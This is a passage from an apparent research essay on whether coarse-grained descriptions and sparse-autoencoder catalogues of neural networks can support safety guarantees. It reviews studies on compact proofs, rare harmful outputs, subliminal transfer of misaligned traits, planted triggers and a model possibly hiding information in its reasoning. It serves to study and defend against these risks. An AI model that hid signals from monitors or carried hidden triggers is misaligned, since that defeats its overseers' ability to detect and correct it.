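| Catalogue | The list is complete | SAEs on Gemma 2 2B leave about 30% of the variance unexplained, and different runs find different latents |
| Catalogue | The labels are correct | Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested |
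| Catalogue | Someone has accounted for the interactions | 1,536 features already form more than a million pairs |
| Coarse description | The observable captures the harm | Many tests use next-token loss, which says little about harm |
| Coarse description | The coarse variables are closed | Proven for some small systems, but not for a language model |
| Coarse description | What it omits has a bounded effect | Known for muon decay, but only average effects for language models |

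The two lists overlap more than they seem to. A catalogue that explains 70% of the variance also needs a bound on what it omits, or a reason to think the other 30% is harmless. Nobody has the perfect catalogue that would make this bound unnecessary.

Closure matters because a model produces many tokens. Suppose a coarse description is wrong by at most 0.001 at each token. If the errors add up, it could be wrong by 1 after a thousand tokens, and the bound for a single token would be of little use. Closed variables avoid this because we can predict their future values from their current ones, without the finer detail.

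The choice of observable is the weakest premise of the coarse approach. A researcher can satisfy the other two premises and still bound the wrong quantity, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. Someone reading a catalogue might still notice the danger, unless it comes from a combination of parts, as in the two password networks.

### Proofs about a small transformer

The strictest existing guarantees come from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. The models got 99.92% of them right on average.

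The team first worked out how the models do it. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. They turned this explanation into 102 ways to prove a minimum accuracy from a model's weights. Wherever a proof leaves part of the model unexplained, it assumes that part does whatever would hurt accuracy most.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
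|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the model into three paths and check each | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation to skip more cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also reduce the attention scores to one main direction | 4 million | 67.5% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the remainder | 4 million | 28.4% |

The one-direction proofs use a coarse description in almost the sense that Greenspan and colleagues intend. The attention scores form a 64 × 64 table, which the proofs summarize mainly by how large each number is. This works because the table's main component is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The guarantees tended to be tighter for models with a higher ratio. The ratio plays a role similar to that of the two masses in muon decay. The proofs in the last two rows make the same simplification, so comparing them shows how much depends on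 bounding the remainder.

Worst-case error bounds become loose when errors pass through several steps. Gross and colleagues also tried to simplify each of the matrices that produce the attention scores separately. When they assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude above the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The gap would grow in deeper networks. Suppose each of ten layers adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double the error it receives. The worst-case total is 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512), or about 10, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice.

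A guaranteed average can also hide rare failures. An accuracy of at least 95.3% allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers. The models actually make about 13,000, and the proof doesn't identify any of them. The bound would have to reach 100% to rule out one specific dangerous input this way.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, because a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound and a simpler explanation should give a shorter proof. It lists two later papers that use the method. Gross and colleagues themselves suggest giving up some certainty and replacing the worst case with a typical case.

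### Assuming independence until shown otherwise

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study reasoning that treats events as independent until there is a reason not to. If two events each have a 10% chance, the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 10%, and a proof has to allow for that whole range. Someone who presumes independence estimates 1% and revises the figure on finding a reason why the events tend to occur together. Christiano and colleagues ask whether a general procedure could formalize such reasoning without also accepting bad arguments, and leave this as an open problem.

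In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a related idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They wanted to estimate the probability that a particular token would be the model's top choice, for inputs from eight formally defined distributions. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The methods under test could run the model only 65,536 times. With that many runs, plain sampling has a 0.7% chance of producing a one-in-ten-million output even once.

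One group of methods used importance sampling, which meant searching for inputs that produce the token, sampling those inputs more often, and correcting for this afterwards. If a method draws an input 1,000 times too often, it counts each occurrence of the token from that input as a thousandth of one. The other group extrapolated from activations. Its main method splits each activation into a part along the direction that favours the token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns n activations into n² artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling.

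*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) questions both the independence assumption and the scoring. The extrapolation method makes the two parts uncorrelated, which guarantees independence only in special cases such as a joint Gaussian. Activations in language models have heavy tails, and the method tended to overestimate the probability of rare events. Importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite for a zero estimate, so they first adjusted all estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a safety team would not have.

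Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in stages. If each of nine stages keeps a tenth of the activations from the one before, the final group represents one case in a billion. The method usually did better than extrapolation when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When the score penalized underestimates heavily, extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. A team checking for catastrophes might therefore prefer extrapolation, even though it is more biased. These experiments also used small transformers.

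### A coarse description of random networks

The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since gone further for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe each layer's activations by their low-order cumulants and calculate how these change from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. If n is the network's width and K is the highest order they track, the estimate's mean squared error shrinks as 1/n^K. They prove a version of this for polynomial activation functions, and their experiments with ReLU networks are consistent with it.

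This method has most of what a coarse description needs: summary variables, a rule for updating them and a known order of error. It also works on one particular network, whereas the wide-network theories of learning average over many. But a coarse description can be good enough for an estimate and still too long for a person to read. At width 256, the covariances alone are more than 30,000 numbers.

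The method estimates the probability of rare events well in networks with four layers. Wu and colleagues gave it about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. With that many samples, events rarer than about 1 in 6,000 are hard to estimate, but the method's relative error stayed below 30% for events as rare as about 1 in 600,000. In networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

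Trained networks are much harder to analyse. The error rates rely on independent random weights, and training creates dependencies among them. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, includes one with 432 parameters. The organisation would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on that model by analysing its weights.

### Forecasts from the outputs alone

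Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, leave the internals aside and study how the riskiest queries change as a sample grows. Each query has some probability of producing harmful output, even if the model nearly always refuses. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that

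−ln Q(n) = C n^(−k)

for large n, with constants C and k that researchers estimate from the ten riskiest queries in a test. For example, if Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000, the formula predicts 0.2% for n = 10,000 and 1.7% for n = 100,000.

Tests of this forecasting method used Claude models and questions about making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes the share was 72%, and the forecasts were too low about a third of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because estimating the probability of any harmful answer would have taken many more samples.

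*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives harmful answers using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the model directly. The method adds a vector to the model's activations to make an unsafe copy that gives harmful answers more often. It then samples from the copy and weights each answer by how much more or less likely the original model is to produce it than the copy. Many questions had a small chance of getting a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them after 10,000 attempts at each.

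Their results also show that a figure for a single query is fragile, since harmless-looking rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one question put to Phi-4, a small open model, it rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues could still use one set of queries to forecast the worst case in another, unseen set. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were probably rewordings of questions already in the first set.

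Jones and colleagues come closest to a safety claim about deployed models, since the public could use several of the models they tested. But they describe outputs rather than internals, and their forecasts are not bounds. They also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and an attacker has good reason to choose queries that don't. None of these studies derives a safety claim about a deployed model from a coarse description of its internals.

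### Combining the two

Knowing some of the parts can make a coarse bound tighter. In the linear example, the discarded directions have a total weight of 0.5. Suppose someone studying the network's circuits finds that one of these directions has a weight of 0.4. Adding it to the description leaves the others with a total weight of √(0.5² − 0.4²) = 0.3, so the largest effect of a unit push falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The remaining directions don't need to be explained as long as 0.3 is within the error budget. The compact proofs already work this way, combining an explanation of the main mechanism with a bound on everything else.

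Angell and colleagues combine an imperfect account of a model with statistics in another way. They use a vector to make an unsafe copy of the model, but that vector may not match how the model represents harm. Because they reweight every answer, a poor vector does not bias their estimate of how likely the original is to give harmful answers, but it does make the estimate noisier. If the copy almost never gives some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, a small sample will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low.

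For trained networks, Wu and colleagues suggest treating the weights as a structured part, which training selected because it lowers the loss, plus a random part. Researchers would explain the first mechanically and describe the second by its cumulants. *Renormalization Redux* proposed something similar, using the example of a metal with impurities. The approach assumes that whatever researchers have not identified as structure behaves like noise, which is risky if the leftover weights contain something that training, or a person, put there. Wu and colleagues think that finding the structured part will probably require the training history, which an outside auditor would have to get from the developer.

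## Can the discarded detail be what matters for safety?

Treating the unexplained part of a network as noise is safe only if nothing dangerous depends on it. Coarse-graining keeps the variables that matter most for typical behaviour, but some dangerous behaviour is rare or depends on small signals. A coarse description may therefore leave out the cause of that behaviour and still pass every test of its average accuracy.

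Most methods that researchers have tried on networks rank variables by an average, such as variance, information or mean loss. A method could instead rank them by their effect on a chosen observable, which is how Greenspan and colleagues define relevance. The claim that discarded details can matter for safety is harder to dispute, because training can make a model change its behaviour sharply when particular words appear, and someone could plant such a trigger on purpose.

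But the argument applies only when the rare behaviour depends on something that the summary variables leave out. It does not apply to a flood, for example, which is rare but is just a very high river level, and any coarse description of the river would include its level.

### How little information a rare event carries

Some methods, including Koch-Janusz and Ringel's, keep the variables that carry the most information. Suppose a model does something harmful with probability p on each query. Learning whether it did so provides, on average,

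H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, and no variable can provide more information than that about the event.

| Probability of the event | Information (bits) | Expected number in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 500 million |
| 1 in 20 | 0.29 | 50 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00000003 | 1 |

By this criterion, a variable that perfectly predicts a harmful behavior with a one-in-a-billion chance per query scores about nine million times lower than one that perfectly predicts a 1-in-20 event. Yet a model that answers a billion queries will produce the harmful behavior once on average, and has a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

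Information doesn't depend on how much harm an event causes. Suppose an ordinary mistake happens once in 20 queries and causes 1 unit of harm, while the rare event happens once in a billion queries and causes a billion units. The expected harm per query is then 0.05 from ordinary mistakes and 1 from the rare event, so a ranking by expected harm puts the rare event first.

### A small coupling that cannot be zero

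Physicists know a related problem with small quantities. In the simplest theory of a magnet near its critical temperature T_c, the free energy per unit of volume depends on the magnetization m as

f(m) = ½ r m² + u m⁴

where r is proportional to T − T_c, and u, the quartic coupling, is positive. The magnet settles at the value of m with the lowest f. Above T_c that value is zero. Below T_c, r is negative and the magnetization has the size √(−r/4u). For r = −0.04, this is 1 if u is 0.01, and 10 if u is 0.0001. If u is zero, f keeps falling as m grows, so there is no lowest point and the theory makes no prediction.

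Coarse-graining by a factor ℓ in d dimensions multiplies r by ℓ² and u by ℓ^(4−d), apart from corrections that the couplings cause in each other. In five dimensions, u therefore halves whenever the length scale doubles, which makes it irrelevant in the technical sense. (Five-dimensional magnets exist only in theory and in simulations. In three dimensions, u grows.)

Setting u to zero because it shrinks under coarse-graining gives a wrong answer. Suppose we coarse-grain by a factor ℓ = |r|^(−1/2), so that r reaches −1. In five dimensions, the original magnetization is ℓ^(−3/2) times the coarse magnetization. The coarse magnetization is 1/(2√u′), where u′ = u/ℓ, so it grows as |r|^(−1/4) near T_c, and the original vanishes as |r|^(1/2). Treating the coarse magnetization as a fixed number would wrongly give |r|^(3/4). When the gap to T_c shrinks by a factor of 100, the magnetization falls by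 a factor of 10, rather than the 32 that the wrong exponent would give.

This coupling is dangerously irrelevant only under some conditions. Leaving it out causes little error above T_c, so a physicist who tested the simplified theory only at those temperatures would find nothing wrong with it.

Greenspan and colleagues warn that a network could also have dangerously irrelevant features, which may be irrelevant near one fixed point and relevant near another. They see this as a reason to choose observables carefully. They also worry that a model could hide information in seemingly random tokens of its written reasoning. Nobody seems to have calculated a flow for a language model in which a feature behaves like u, so the term is only an analogy. The analogy also fits small signals better than rare events, because u affects every magnet below T_c and any measurement on a cold magnet would reveal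 the mistake of discarding it.

### The smallest singular values

Weight matrices allow a more direct test of whether small components are unimportant. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts along different perpendicular directions, and these amounts are its singular values. One way to compress a network is to set the smallest singular values to zero.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular values of each weight matrix in BERT (an older language model), Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B with those of a random matrix. A large random matrix that is four times as long as it is wide has singular values between 0.5 and 1.5 in suitable units, so values outside this range suggest that training produced them. They found values both above and below this range in Pythia's fully connected layers. A very small value may mean that the network has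 learned to weaken signals along a particular direction.

They then took all of Pythia's matrices of one type, deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Deleting the largest tenth did a lot of damage, as expected. But in the fully connected layers, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting a tenth from the middle.

Staats and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, which means they trained it further on a narrower task, answering yes-or-no questions. When they deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the variation between five runs, but it fell sharply when they did so afterwards. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through these small values, and they warn that compressing a model after alignment training could remove the alignment. They did not test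 this on an aligned model. The comparison is also uneven, because fine-tuning could repair the damage only when the values were deleted first.

In a smaller experiment, Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one normally and one with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The normal classifier reached 53.5% accuracy and the partly frozen one 46%. They then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in those two layers. The normal classifier's accuracy fell only to 50%, while the other's fell to chance. How much detail one can safely discard from a layer therefore depends on what the later layers have learned to use, which one cannot determine from that layer's singular values alone.

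### What SAEs leave out

An SAE discards whatever its reconstruction misses. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remainder in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. A linear map from the original activation explained between 15% and 72% of the remainder's variance, depending on the SAE. This predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, so they think it contains the features that a larger dictionary would find.

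At a fixed sparsity, the part that the map could not predict stayed about the same size in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, though it shrank somewhat in other layers. A new SAE trained on this part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for an SAE trained on the predictable part, and its latents were harder to interpret. Leaving out either part raised the model's next-token loss roughly in proportion to the part's size.

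A bigger dictionary may therefore never remove the whole remainder. Whether the remainder is dangerous is still unclear, because average loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about rare behaviour. A linear probe on the activation usually explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the squared size of the remainder, so an auditor might use such a probe to flag the tokens on which an SAE is least reliable.

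In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose an observable closer to safety, namely whether a user's prompt to Gemma 2 9B has harmful intent. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards). Some harmless test prompts looked harmful, such as those that only asked the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

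The team scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. On familiar test prompts, a probe on the SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than a linear probe on the full activations. On unfamiliar prompts, the full-activation probe scored 0.999 and the reconstruction probe scored 0.048 lower, which means the reconstruction probe ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the other. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced this gap to 0.039. The SAE had discarded information that mattered for detecting harm, and a test on familiar prompts would have missed most of the loss.

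Smith and colleagues are unsure why the SAE did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have failed to learn the right ones. Other evidence on whether SAEs are useful is mixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs beat simpler methods on some datasets, but that adding SAEs to those methods did not consistently improve results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) finds that SAEs can steer a model's behaviour nearly as well as a reference fine-tuning method if researchers select the latents with a supervised procedure.

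### Traits hidden in numbers

Seemingly meaningless detail can also carry a trait from one model to another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and punctuation, and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. In the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the fine-tuned copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

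The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher fine-tuned on insecure computer code, which makes a model behave badly in general. They also removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666, from the data. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions in about 10% of cases, roughly ten times as often as the students of well-behaved teachers. When students learned from filtered solutions to mathematics problems instead of numbers, the rate was about 8% for the student of the misaligned teacher and less than 1% for the others. The trait passed only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. Neither people nor language models could reliably detect it in the data.

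Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain the effect. If the student copies the teacher by reducing a squared error, the argument is short. Suppose both start from the same weights and the teacher's weights then move by a small training step Δ. To first order, the teacher's outputs on any set of inputs change by JΔ, where the matrix J contains the slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small step towards those outputs moves the student's weights by

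Δ′ = c JᵀJΔ

for some small positive c. The overlap between the two moves is Δ · Δ′ = c‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction whatever the inputs are about, unless JΔ happens to be zero. The theorem doesn't say how large the effect will be after many steps.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fragile in open models. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that restricts the change in each weight matrix to the product of two thin matrices, whose shared width is the rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 20.8% at rank 8 and 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, and they did not see it in Llama 3.1. They could not check whether the same is true of OpenAI's models,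 because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning. According to Nature Asia, Cloud and colleagues caution that they studied simple traits and that the mechanism is still unclear.

Subliminal learning only partly supports the argument about discarded detail. A coarse description of the training numbers, based on their meaning, would have lost the trait. But the trait was easy to see in the student's answers, and below rank 64 the largest singular direction of the weight change alone reproduced most of it. A coarse description of the weight change would therefore have kept most of the trait.

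### Choosing what to keep

One reply to the argument is to choose the dangerous behaviour as the observable. The DeepMind experiment shows that this can work, since a few thousand labelled prompts were enough to find a linear probe that reduced thousands of activations to a single number. But someone has to think of the danger first and collect examples of it. A dataset of ordinary queries will probably not contain a one-in-a-billion event, so researchers would have to provoke it artificially. The artificial version may depend on different details of the network.

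Researchers could also coarse-grain separately for each context. Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt in a million, and a feature is active in half the prompts with the trigger and in no others. The feature carries about 0.00001 bits across all prompts, but 1 bit among prompts with the trigger, which is the maximum for a yes-or-no feature. A separate description of those prompts would therefore probably keep it.

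Experiments by Nief and colleagues show how much the context can matter. They trained a Qwen student at rank 8 with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers. With Qwen's default system prompt, it mentioned them in 0.9%, less often than before training. Someone who tested it only with the default prompt would have concluded that training had made it mention wolves less often.

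But separate descriptions help only if researchers know which contexts to separate. Twenty yes-or-no properties of a prompt define more than a million contexts, and describing each one would take as much work as compiling a catalogue. Those properties also might not include a secret phrase that someone chose as a trigger.

In principle, the best way to address this concern is to bound the effect of the discarded part directly, as Greenspan and colleagues propose. A bound would also cover triggers that nobody has thought of, as long as the harm shows up in the chosen observable. But the measurements on SAEs give the discarded part's average effects, and even in a simple linear example the worst-case effect can be a hundred times the typical one.

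One could enforce such a bound by deleting the discarded part whenever the model runs, so that later layers receive only the reconstruction. The discarded part could no longer have any effect, but the remaining latents could still cause harm. Deletion might also remove detail that protects users. When Staats and colleagues deleted BERT's smallest singular values, the model lost much of what it had learned in fine-tuning. If a model's refusals depend on small signals in the same way, the simplified model could be more dangerous than the original.

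### Does a catalogue do better?

SAEs are the usual tool for cataloguing features, so the evidence about what they leave out counts against catalogues at least as much as against coarse descriptions. SAE training also favours common features over rare ones, as Michaud and colleagues' model illustrates. Engels and colleagues cite work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that found SAEs learn concepts predictably according to how often the concepts occur.

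A catalogue does have the advantage that nobody needs to choose an observable in advance. While comparing harmful and harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for telling them apart responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so they corrected the dataset before the final comparison. A probe trained to detect harmful intent would probably have used this clue without revealing it. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports similar discoveries with simpler methods, so a catalogue may not be necessary to make them. A catalogue also covers only the dangers for which the SAE has learned a latent, and the SAE is least likely to have learned one for the rarest dangers.
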